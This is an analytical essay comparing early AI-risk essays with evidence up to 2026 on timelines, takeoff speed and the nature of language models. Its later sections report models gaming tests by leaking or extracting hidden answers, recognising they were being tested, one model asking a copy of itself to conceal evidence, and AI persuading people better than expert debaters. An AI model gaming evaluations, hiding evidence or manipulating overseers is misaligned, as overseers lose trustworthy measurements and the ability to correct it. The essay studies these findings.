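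Of the 170 respondents, 72 had attended conferences in Oxford on human-level AI. That group had the highest response rate, at 65 per cent. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers replied. In his corrections to Urban's essay, Muehlhauser recommended using the answers from the most-cited researchers, whose median year for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI was 2050. He added that the difference from 2040 was not big.

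The choice of group matters more for Urban's next step. Müller and Bostrom had also asked how likely superintelligence was within two years of human-level AI, and within thirty. The combined median answers were 10 and 75 per cent. In the second part of his Wait But Why series, Urban guessed that the same people would have put the 50 per cent mark at about twenty years, and added this to 2040 to get 2060. His guess is fair, since a straight line between the two answers gives nineteen years. But the most-cited researchers answered 5 and 50 per cent, which puts their halfway mark at thirty years. Added to their 2050, that gives 2080. Adding medians together is crude in either case, and Urban admits that the numbers are speculative. Still, a reader who took Muehlhauser's advice would have arrived at a date twenty years later than Urban's.

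Urban also says that over half of the experts were almost certain of human-level AI within a teenager's lifetime. The median year for a 90 per cent chance was 2075, but this excludes 28 people who said the chance would never reach 90 per cent. If they are included, roughly four in ten gave 2075 or earlier.

Alexander compresses the survey further. In a brief sentence on whether it is too early to worry, he says that leading AI scientists expect human-level AI "on average" as early as 2040, with above-human-level AI "following shortly after". In the survey, the leading scientists said 2050, and most of the whole group thought above-human-level AI was unlikely to follow within two years. Both changes make the danger seem nearer.

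Urban's other dates come from Kurzweil. Urban presents them as only a little more ambitious than the survey's, and vouches for Kurzweil's good forecasting record. Muehlhauser pointed out that the 86 per cent accuracy rate in the article Urban linked to came from Kurzweil's own grading of his predictions, and that independent graders gave him a much lower score. Muehlhauser still guessed that the record was pretty impressive. But he suspected that "approximately zero" specialists would accept two other dates in Urban's essay: advanced nanotechnology by the 2020s and a reverse-engineered brain by 2030.

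Müller and Bostrom warned that AI predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when people make them, and 2040 was 25 years away when Urban wrote.

Surveys in the next few years gave later dates. The median in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* was 2057, perhaps partly because the organisers had changed the definition of human-level AI to rule out weaker readings. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that survey, reports that 67 per cent of researchers thought progress had been faster in the second half of their career and 10 per cent in the first half. The median career was only six years long, so a typical respondent was comparing one three-year period with the next.

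A 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gave a median of 2060. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median was still 2060 in 2022, then fell to 2047 in 2023. The same review warns that answers depend heavily on how the question is worded and that optimists about the field may be more likely to reply. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median of 2050 among its experts. That figure assumes that human-level AI arrives before 2100 and uses a more demanding definition than Müller and Bostrom did.

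For several years, Urban's date of 2040 looked early compared with the latest surveys. It now looks less early, though none of this shows whether he was right. A median that can move thirteen years between one annual survey and the next is a poor basis for planning, and the essays would have lost little by giving a wide range.

### What Etzioni's survey could show

Some of the people who worried most about AI expected it later than others did. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two advocates of safety research said they expected powerful AI later than most AI scientists did. They wanted safety research to begin early because they thought it would take decades. Bostrom thought the surveys gave too little weight to later dates.

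A dispute in the autumn of 2016 depended on this distinction. On 20 September, the date on Alexander's FAQ, *MIT Technology Review* published an article by Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, under a headline saying that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. Etzioni had commissioned a survey in which, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the American association of AI researchers asked 193 of its fellows when they thought people would achieve superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, 7.5 per cent expected it in ten to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose "more than 25 years" and 25 per cent chose "never".

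Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had asked only about dates. He had treated anything over 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that people who chose that answer saw no threat. Russell had chosen it himself and was worried. Bostrom had asked about outcomes in his survey, and more than half of the most-cited researchers who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell added that Bostrom's argument had never depended on superintelligence being close.

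They were right about what Etzioni's question could show, but their own figure needs some care. "More than half" of 29 people may be as few as fifteen, and "bad" covers much more than extinction. The most-cited researchers gave an existential catastrophe an average chance of 8 per cent, which is still far too high to ignore but less than half the 18 per cent average for the whole survey.

Etzioni's results are more useful as evidence about dates. They fit well with the answers of the most-cited researchers, who gave human-level AI an even chance by 2050 and so would be unlikely to expect superintelligence by 2041. They fit badly with Alexander's "shortly after". In a response dated 2 November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He also said he and his critics agreed on the need for data, but did not withdraw his argument.

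### Slow, moderate and fast takeoffs

Alexander thought the speed of improvement mattered more than the starting date. His *Superintelligence FAQ* describes three scenarios. For the slow one he invents an intelligence scale on which rats score 10, chimps 30, a village idiot 60, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Computers start at the rat's level in 2020 and gain two points a year. They reach the average person in 2070 and Einstein in 2120, which leaves fifty years when some people are still cleverer than the machines and can test them and build institutions to deal with them. (At two points a year the machines should actually get there five years sooner.)

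He then argues that this scale is misleading. Evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like animals to chimps, but only about five million to get from chimps to people, and the difference between an average person and Einstein is ordinary variation. He redraws the scale with chimps at 60, the idiot at 90, the average person at 98 and Einstein at 100. At the same two points a year, computers would match the idiot in 2050, the average person in 2054 and Einstein in 2055, which cuts the warning from fifty years to one.

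This is a good argument against assuming that the range of human intelligence is wide, but the time evolution took over each step is a doubtful guide to how hard engineers will find it. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce animals that could see and walk, and almost none to produce chess players, yet engineers built strong chess programs before robots that could see and walk well.

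His second timetable for a moderate takeoff takes the history of computer Go and adds fifty years to every date. Machines show some abilities of a young child in 2047, are still less intelligent than a clever adult in late 2065, and are far beyond Einstein in 2066. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and get immediate feedback on whether it has improved. Few human jobs allow this, so the comparison is weaker than it looks.

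Alexander's fast takeoff lasts days or weeks, and the example in Urban's first part is faster. In the passage quoted in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, a computer reaches the understanding of a four-year-old, unifies the two main theories of physics within an hour, and 90 minutes later is 170,000 times as intelligent as a human. Urban says this "could happen", and that many thinkers in the field consider a very quick transition likely.

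Muehlhauser objected that these thinkers were still a minority, as the 10 per cent answer in the survey showed. He also pointed out that much knowledge comes from dealing with the world, where even a one-second experiment is slow by a computer's standards. And he questioned Urban's claim that most models of the route to human-level AI involve self-improvement, because he thought human engineers would do most of the work until shortly before that point and self-improvement would take over afterwards. His corrections deserve some trust, since he was recruiting for MIRI at the end of the same post and had reason to make the danger sound close.

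### The sum behind a breakthrough every second

One of Alexander's arguments for a fast takeoff rests on a calculation. He supposes that an Einstein-level machine makes one breakthrough every five years, as Einstein himself might have, and then moves to a computer that runs it two hundred times as fast. It would then make forty breakthroughs a year, or about one every nine days. If it studies AI, it can use each breakthrough to speed itself up before starting on the next.

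He says that each breakthrough makes the machine 10 per cent faster, but his dates fit a slightly different rule, that each gap is 10 per cent shorter than the one before. The gaps are then 9 days, 8.1 days, 7.29 days and so on. Their total is:

9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90 days

An unlimited number of breakthroughs therefore fits into the first three months of the year. The gap between breakthroughs falls to one second after about 129 of them, when the machine is working almost 800,000 times as fast as in January. (If each breakthrough made it exactly 10 per cent faster, the total would be 99 days.) Alexander calls this exponential growth, but it is faster than that, because the machine's speed would reach infinity on a particular date unless something stopped it. Exponential growth never does this. Alexander says that something will stop the process, and that physics sets the limit.

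The calculation assumes that the hundredth breakthrough takes no more work than the first. Research usually gets harder as people use up the easier ideas. If each breakthrough needs a fixed percentage more work than the last, and the machine speeds up as before, each gap is 0.9 times the previous gap, multiplied by the factor by which the work grows.

| Extra work for each new breakthrough | Change in the gap | Result |
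|---|---|---|
| None | 10% shorter | No limit to the number of breakthroughs within 90 days |
| 5% | 5.5% shorter | The same, within about 164 days |
| 11.1% | None | One breakthrough every nine days indefinitely |
| 15% | 3.5% longer | The gap doubles after about 20 breakthroughs |

A rise in difficulty of about 11 per cent cancels the acceleration, because 0.9 × 1.111 is almost exactly 1. The machine still gets about seventy times faster over a year, but it uses all the extra speed on harder problems. Whether the result is an explosion or a fizzle therefore depends on a few percentage points in how much the difficulty rises, which Alexander doesn't mention and nobody could measure in 2016.

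The calculation also assumes that only thinking takes time. Suppose, as Muehlhauser's objection suggests, that one of the original nine days is spent on an experiment that a faster mind can't shorten. Even if the other eight days keep shrinking, the machine can never make more than one breakthrough a day. That is still nine times its starting pace, and might well be alarming, but the machine would no longer have done everything by a date in April.

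Alexander expects readers to accuse him of extrapolating a trend too far. His best reply is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling, which held for decades while people dismissed it as absurd. But Moore's Law is also an example of research getting harder. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work finding that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research effort. Chips kept improving because companies kept adding engineers. A machine improving itself would have to supply all that extra effort from its own gains.

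### What had happened by late 2026

Alexander and Piper both reassured doubters by saying what AI couldn't yet do. Alexander wrote in 2016 that no AI could pass a first-grade reading comprehension test. Piper wrote in 2018 that nobody knew how to design a system that reads a book and retains an understanding of the concepts. She paired this with a robotics problem, finding a particular desk in an unfamiliar building.

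The statements about reading went out of date quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that the best language models were barely coherent in 2019 but could answer questions fluently by early 2023. An editor's note in Alexander's FAQ reports that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored better than 89 per cent of people on the bar exam and two American admissions tests. These tests include passages much harder than anything a six-year-old reads. The results don't show whether a model understands a book in the sense Piper meant, but they would have surprised most readers of either essay.

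Neither Alexander nor Piper was making a forecast. Alexander follows his remark with a warning that the "apparent safety might be illusory", and Piper says it would be wrong to conclude that human-level AI is a long way off. Both warnings have held up well. The hypothetical timelines have proved less accurate, at least on language. In Alexander's Go scenario, for example, machines only begin to show some of a young child's abilities in 2047.

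METR's time horizons give a more continuous record. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that GPT-4 completed half of the tasks that take a skilled person 3.5 minutes, and that GPT-5, released in August 2025, completed half of those that take 214 minutes. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. The time horizon therefore doubled nearly eight times in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, or about once every four and a half months. METR found a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole period since 2019, so growth has sped up.

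A correction in March 2026 reduced these figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview is "at least 16 hours", and METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A 12-hour horizon also makes a system sound more useful than it is, because the system fails half the time on tasks of that length. The figures also come mostly from software tasks, where a computer can check the answer.

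Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many AI tests into a single Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored about 126 on it, GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen at a fairly steady 14 to 16 points a year. A loop like Alexander's would produce one speed-up after another, but the index shows only one so far. A steady rise in the index could still hide an acceleration in what the systems can do, because its points are not units of intelligence.

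The clearest signs that AI has begun to work on AI come from Anthropic. The company reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged in May. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, with people supervising. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these figures, and used its own models to make the ratings behind the second. The figures also don't show how much faster the work is going, since AI may be taking over tasks that weren't causing delays.

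This record is closest to what Alexander calls a moderate takeoff. In three years, machines have gone from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of a working day or more, which is much faster than his slow scenario and much slower than his fast one. Progress has also been smoother than it was in Go. But the essays' most dramatic claims are about what happens after machines match people at research, so smooth progress before that point can't refute them.

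### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Piper quotes I. J. Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues show that this doesn't follow, because even if AI takes over all research on AI, progress can slow down when ideas become harder to find or another input runs short. The inputs they list are human judgement, data, and computing power for experiments, running the AI researchers and training new models.

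They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues when the supply of researchers and chips stops growing. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps find still better algorithms. They measure the strength of this loop by multiplying two numbers, the percentage rise in capability from a 1 per cent gain in algorithms and the percentage rise in the rate of discovery from a 1 per cent gain in capability. They then add the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which includes the growing difficulty of research. Growth speeds up by itself if the total is above 1, is exponential if it is exactly 1, and fades if it is below 1 unless people keep adding resources.

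Using Epoch's index, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that one extra point of capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent to pass this threshold. They estimate from AI engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the actual gain has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. In terms of Alexander's machine, each breakthrough now makes the next one easier, but not by enough to offset the growing difficulty of research. On this estimate, rapid progress still depends on companies adding chips and people.

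Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and both numbers in it could be far off. Engineers' reports of their own productivity are a weak measure, and companies have published little about how fast their algorithms improve. The researchers also think the 9 per cent has been rising, so they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon. Their calculation is evidence against the view that an explosion is already under way, but much weaker evidence against Alexander's view that one is possible. They add that AI might become very good at improving its own test scores without improving as much at other work. Urban's scenario doesn't allow for this, because his machine becomes better at everything at once.

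Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold in a different way. He divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder. A small improvement grows from one generation of AI to the next if this ratio is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. For Alexander's machine, the ratio is about 2.2 if each breakthrough needs 5 per cent more work, and about 0.75 if it needs 15 per cent more. The model is theoretical, and Burtsev doesn't claim to know the ratio for any real laboratory.

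His model also includes the time needed to turn an improvement into a working successor, which Alexander's example leaves out. With a ratio of 2, the extra gain can double at most once per development cycle, however fast the research goes. Today's developers have to train and test a new model before it can help with the next one. If that cycle takes several months, a takeoff in days is ruled out, though a machine that could rewrite itself in an afternoon would not face the same limit.

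Two of Burtsev's results are less comforting. Improvements that spread between laboratories can make the whole industry self-amplifying even when no single laboratory is. This supports Robin Hanson's doubt that one project would race ahead of the world, but gives no reason to expect the world to go slowly. Also, a system just past the threshold initially looks like ordinary fast progress, so charts such as METR's and Epoch's might not show the change at first. Alexander wanted people to prepare early because a fast takeoff would leave no time afterwards. If Burtsev is right, some of the time to prepare might also pass before people knew that a takeoff had begun.

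## What kind of AI did they picture, and what kind arrived?

The essays' warnings depend on how soon and how fast powerful AI arrives, and also on what kind of machine it is: who builds it, where its goal comes from, what it learns from and whether the public uses it before it becomes powerful. The most capable systems of 2026 are language models. A few heavily funded companies train them on vast amounts of human writing and sell access. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). Little in Urban's essay would have led a reader to expect this, and Piper's includes only some of it.

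### Who builds it, and who uses it first

The small start-up that builds Turry fits Urban's view that many techniques for building innovative AI need little capital, so the work can go on "in the nooks and crannies of society" without anyone monitoring it. In his reply, Muehlhauser agreed that an AI project is harder to spot than a uranium enrichment plant, but he thought it would be easy to track the top researchers, since a list of 500 would probably include the best 150 in the world. If Geoffrey Hinton or Ilya Sutskever went underground, others in the field would notice, just as physicists noticed when colleagues who had begun work on the atomic bomb stopped presenting at conferences.

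Secret development has since become even harder, because training a leading model takes far more hardware than a small start-up could afford. But outsiders still depend on the developers for much of what they know. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR says it understood the review as a check for confidential details and changed none of its conclusions as a result. It also warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

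Alexander was closer to right about who would build AI. His examples are Google and the Chinese government, and he expects other teams to catch up. He points out that only about ten years after Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, everybody had an equally good program on a laptop. Piper's list of likely builders, which runs from start-ups to governments, is still largely accurate, though OpenAI, which she counts as a nonprofit, now sells its models.

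None of the three imagined the public using a general-purpose system for years while it was still unreliable. Turry never reaches a customer, and Alexander's superintelligence talks only to security experts in a cave. Piper mentions that AI already chooses people's search results and Facebook posts, but she counts those systems as narrow. Releasing systems early has given people a long time to find faults in weaker models. It has also given the companies customers, which gives them a reason to keep going that Turry's makers didn't yet have.

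| Assumption | Where it appears | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A small, obscure team could build it | Urban, Turry's story | Miss: a few rich companies build the leading models |
| A large technology company builds it | Alexander, 2.1.2 and 5.5; Piper, 5 | Hit |
| People meet it only once it is powerful | Urban, Turry's story; Alexander, 3.2 | Miss: the public used weak versions first |
| One general method replaces many special ones | Piper, 1 | Hit |
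| Its makers write its goal in code | Urban; Alexander, 5.5 | Miss: training shapes its behaviour, and users set tasks in plain language |
| Training may teach it a different goal from the intended one | Piper, 1 and 8 | Hit, on the evidence of cheating in tests |
| It understands what people want | Alexander, 4.1; Piper, 8 | Hit, and well before superintelligence |
| It follows instructions exactly as written | Alexander, 5.3 | Mostly a miss for requests, though models do exploit flawed tests |
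| It is good at persuasion | Alexander, 3.1.1; Urban | Hit in written conversation |

### Learning from people

One of Urban's better guesses, though easy to miss, is a fair sketch of a language model. Turry has a simple module for recognising speech and replying. To help her learn English, the engineers upload a handful of books and articles, and her conversation improves so much that they start talking to her for fun. Urban treats this as a side effect of a handwriting project, and the books don't change her goal.

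He is equally sure that a friendly manner would be superficial. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, seems human because people programmed it to. If it became superintelligent by teaching itself, he says, it would soon lose its human manner and value human life no more than a calculator does. Muehlhauser is more careful and says the answer depends on the design. But he thinks copying human psychology in any detail is almost certainly not the quickest route to human-level AI, just as engineers did not build planes by copying birds closely.

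Developers ended up training language models on human writing. These models don't copy how human minds work, so this isn't quite the approach Muehlhauser ruled out. Still, a model trained on millions of arguments, apologies and recipes is much less alien than the superintelligent spider Urban used as a comparison. It may also have picked up human faults that the spider would lack.

Piper described how researchers were moving from separate techniques for vision, language and games to approaches that, by 2018, could tackle all three. She warned that people were building systems they didn't understand. She expected AI to become more general, but her examples were still mostly programs that learned by playing one game, and she didn't foresee that most of the generality would come from text.

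Urban described developers racing to build AI who give an early system a simple goal just to get it working and plan to revise it with safety in mind later. Muehlhauser doubted that this could work. He imagined a security expert who is given three years to make Microsoft Windows impossible to hack and says it can't be done, because nobody designed Windows for that and no last-minute module will change it. Today's developers work in roughly the order Urban described, first training a model to predict text and then training it to behave. The result is good enough to sell, but Muehlhauser was asking whether it would be good enough for a superintelligence. He later added a note saying that people who have studied the question disagree.

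### Does it have a goal at all?

To show that machines have programmed goals, Urban points to a satnav, which aims to find the best route, and to Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, which aims to answer questions accurately. Muehlhauser objected that most AI systems of 2015 had no goal in this sense. As far as he could tell from outside Apple, Siri followed a long list of rules about what to output for different requests and wasn't trying to be useful to the phone's owner. One part of it might have a goal, such as finding the most likely transcription of what someone had said, but the system as a whole didn't.

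He expected goals to matter more as systems became more autonomous. Nobody could write instructions for a Predator drone that covered every combination of take-off point, destination and wind, so the operator gives it a destination and the drone works out how to get there.

This has proved a good guide to language models. On its own, a model only predicts the next word, which hardly counts as pursuing a goal. A coding agent is more like the drone. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the model inside such an agent as reading the task, thinking step by step and deciding which actions will complete it. Someone who asks an agent to repair a faulty program gives it a goal, and the agent will try one approach after another to reach it. So Muehlhauser's objection was right about the systems of 2015 and still applies to a plain chatbot, but not to agents.

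An agent's goal is still unlike Turry's. Urban repeats Bostrom's distinction between an oracle, which answers questions, a genie, which carries out a command and waits for the next one, and a sovereign, which pursues a broad aim in the world indefinitely. Chatbots are roughly oracles and coding agents are roughly genies, but Turry is a sovereign. As Alexander's own distinction implies, an agent whose task ends when the program works has much less reason to seize the world's computers than one with an open-ended task. But users can set open-ended tasks too, and training might give a model habits that persist across tasks.

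### Would it take people literally?

Alexander gives two accounts of how an order could go wrong. In section 4.1, the machine knows that people won't like its missile cure for cancer, but goes ahead because the command doesn't mention what they like. Section 5.3 describes a loophole in which a virus does the killing. He says a human judge would close this loophole with common sense, but that it "may be a genuinely hard problem" for a computer, which follows instructions exactly as written.

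These accounts are hard to reconcile. A machine that can predict people's horror also knows what they mean by killing, so the virus shouldn't puzzle it, though it might ignore what they mean. Alexander probably had in mind a machine with a goal written in computer code and a separate intelligence that serves that goal. The intelligence can understand everything, but the code contains only what the programmers typed. If so, the programmers face the hard problem of writing a rule that covers every case. He never says this, and a reader could easily imagine a machine that is brilliant at everything except language.

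Piper avoids confusing what an AI understands with what it values. She says an AI will understand "just fine" that people value love and happiness, and not just Google's share price, but its own values will still come from the goal system it started with. On her account, greater intelligence improves an AI's knowledge of what people want without making it more inclined to provide it.

Today's language models don't take ordinary requests too literally. A chatbot asked to make a letter as short as possible doesn't return an empty page. The models are far from superintelligent, so they developed this good sense much earlier than the essays suggested. People have disagreed since 2023 about what this implies about the danger.

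### The argument over GPT-4

Matthew Barnett (2023) began the dispute on LessWrong with *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, which he aimed at Yudkowsky and two of his MIRI colleagues, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. Barnett divided the problem of giving a machine human values into two tasks. The first is to produce an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and the second is to get a powerful AI to care about the function's judgments. He argued that MIRI had presented both tasks as hard, and that GPT-4 showed the first was easier than MIRI had claimed.

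Barnett supported this with MIRI's own examples. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. In an older essay by Yudkowsky, a genie is asked to get somebody's mother out of a building and does so in a way that doesn't keep her safe. GPT-4, by contrast, generally did what Barnett meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He suggested that people could soon ask a later model whether an outcome was good or bad and use its answers as the function they needed.

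Barnett said explicitly that he wasn't accusing MIRI of expecting AI to misunderstand people, or claiming that GPT-4 cared about them. Many readers thought he was making the accusation anyway, and Yudkowsky's reply begins with it. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what a person would approve of. The hard part was getting the right thing into its preferences. Human wishes are complicated, which makes them harder to instill than simple ones, even in a machine that can describe them perfectly.

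A commenter on MIRI's side said a program could just as well phone a random number and ask whoever answered what was good. That would also provide a judge of outcomes, but nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. Another commenter thought the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow, lacks the context and is less intelligent than the machine, whereas a language model's understanding of human values is part of the same system that makes the decisions. The second commenter has the stronger argument if developers can make the system act on that understanding, which is the point in dispute.

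Barnett quotes one of Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI, who admitted that the two of them hadn't expected AI to handle language so well so early, for instance before it could match people at science in general. Barnett guessed that expecting this ability to come late explained much of the old pessimism. If a machine learns to understand people only when it is about to become superintelligent, nobody has time to use that understanding to make it safe.

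In a review of his own post a year later, Barnett stated the point more simply. Around 2015, he said, people on LessWrong commonly imagined that programmers would give a general AI a goal and that it would follow the goal rigidly to a disastrous extreme. Language models usually do what the user meant. This version is a fair criticism of two of the core essays. Urban describes a machine that paralyses people's faces to make them smile, and Alexander describes one that cures cancer with missiles. The criticism applies much less to Piper, who never relied on a machine misreading a sentence.

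It also doesn't refute Alexander's section 4.1, because a model can say truthfully what people want and still act on something else. In the comments on Barnett's post, Vojta Kovarik argued that current models do care about people's preferences, but that the real problem was making them care robustly, so that the caring carries over to new situations and survives much stronger pressure to achieve results. He said he would change his mind if developers could, without extra filters, make a model that users couldn't trick into breaking its rules. Max H, another commenter, doubted that such systems had anything properly called preferences. Talking to a chatbot seems unlikely to settle that question, but people can check what a model does when the easiest way to get a good score is not what its users want.

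### When passing the test is easier than doing the work

METR ran into this problem while trying to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same software setup. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

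The time horizon then depended on what METR did with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon at 50 per cent success | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The top estimate is nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer points out, and the bottom one is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting it as success treats finding the answer as the same as doing the work. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. METR considers none of the three figures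 robust, and judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

This is specification gaming on a much larger scale than in Piper's examples. The jumping creatures that grew into poles had no understanding of what their makers wanted. GPT-5.6 Sol can read its instructions, and it broke some of the rules in them. Its behavior looks more like Piper's eighth answer, in which the system understands people well enough but does something else. The most likely reason is that training rewarded models for passing tests, which is only a rough measure of good work. On this reading, Barnett is right that a model doesn't twist a user's words, but the older worry still applies to the score its makers used in training.

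Other researchers have found the same behaviour without looking for it. *Coding or Cheating?* describes an effort to build practice tasks for coding agents and pick out the hard ones. On those, nearly every leading model tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, even though the researchers had strengthened the environment against this. The attempts recurred across different problems, and some models recognised that they were in a test and carried on. Because the researchers selected hard problems, the result doesn't show how often models cheat on everyday work, where an honest solution is more often within reach.

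Rates elsewhere are much lower. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that use software tools, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from zero for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two Claude models succeeded at 86 and 88 per cent of the tasks, so they weren't avoiding exploits by giving up. Those zeros should be reassuring, but only about that set of tasks. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which used 21 text games where researchers had planted ways to cheat, a model's tendency to cheat in one setting didn't predict what it would do in another.

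That inconsistency is also evidence about whether the models have goals. Turry pursues the same goal in every situation. A model that cheats in one game and plays fairly in the next looks more like a collection of habits than a machine with a single hidden aim, such as getting the highest score by any means. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some of the planted bugs were harder to find than others, and a model can't exploit a bug it hasn't found.

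*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests whether more training cures reward hacking. It uses text versions of AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of miniature worlds that DeepMind researchers designed in 2017. Each world gives the player a visible reward and keeps a hidden score for behaving safely. Leading models earned high visible rewards but failed on the hidden score, although nobody had trained them on these worlds. In a world about being interrupted, good hidden scores came from models misunderstanding the situation.

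The researchers then trained smaller models by rewarding them for good play, but this didn't help. The models were already competent enough to find a profitable strategy early, and they settled on it before they had come across the safe one. Several changes to the training method made no difference. The experiments used toy worlds and fairly small models, and the researchers say the next step is to show the same thing in coding agents. Still, the finding goes against the natural hope that a model that starts out sensible will be easier to train to behave safely.

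METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported so much cheating and other bad behaviour, because worse tendencies would probably have shown up as well. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR says it may become more worried if later models seem much better behaved, since they might only have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is close to Alexander's argument about testing a weak machine, but METR is applying it to a real model.

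### The charming machine

Alexander warned readers not to imagine AI as a nerd who is brilliant at technology but clueless with people. He argued that persuasion is a skill like any other, and that a superintelligence might understand the hopes and fears of everyone it dealt with. He named Hitler as a lower bound on how persuasive it could be. He also suggested that it might find a pattern of buzzes and hums that put listeners into a trance, though he admitted this sounded silly to him.

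In 2026 he can claim some support. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, which included 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted to an AI about something unrelated to politics.

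The human side was strong. It included roughly the top tenth of the 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned after about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

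| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in percentage points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 275 people had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

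The explanation for the AI's success is less sinister than Alexander's. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half over each, while the AI averaged 294 words and began almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length, it no longer outperformed the coached debaters. So the AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information, faster, and there was no sign that it had special insight into people. The researchers had also instructed it to persuade by giving information, so the experiments can't show how well it would do by appealing to people's fears.

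The AI's effect of about 13 points on a single policy question is large for a short conversation, but far short of Urban's picture of an adult persuading a four-year-old. People also had to choose the cause the AI argued for. A campaign or a swindler could already do the same, which is a more immediate danger than the one Alexander had in mind. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn of his version, in which a system with the wrong aims might use persuasion on the people whose job is to check it. Their participants were members of the public, most of whom had no reason to be wary. An engineer who already suspects a model of cheating would presumably be harder to persuade, though she might also be exposed to many more of its replies.

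## Did reading the essays change anyone's mind?

Scott Alexander tested two of the three core essays on readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, in the autumn of 2016, two years before Piper wrote the third. In his call for volunteers, *AI Persuasion Experiment* (Alexander, 2016), he said he had been trying to write a persuasive essay about AI risk and wanted to see whether anyone else's was better before promoting his own. He also wanted to know how well persuasive essays work in general. His readers became slightly more worried about AI, and most of the change lasted at least a month, but no essay was clearly more persuasive than the others.

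### The 2016 experiment

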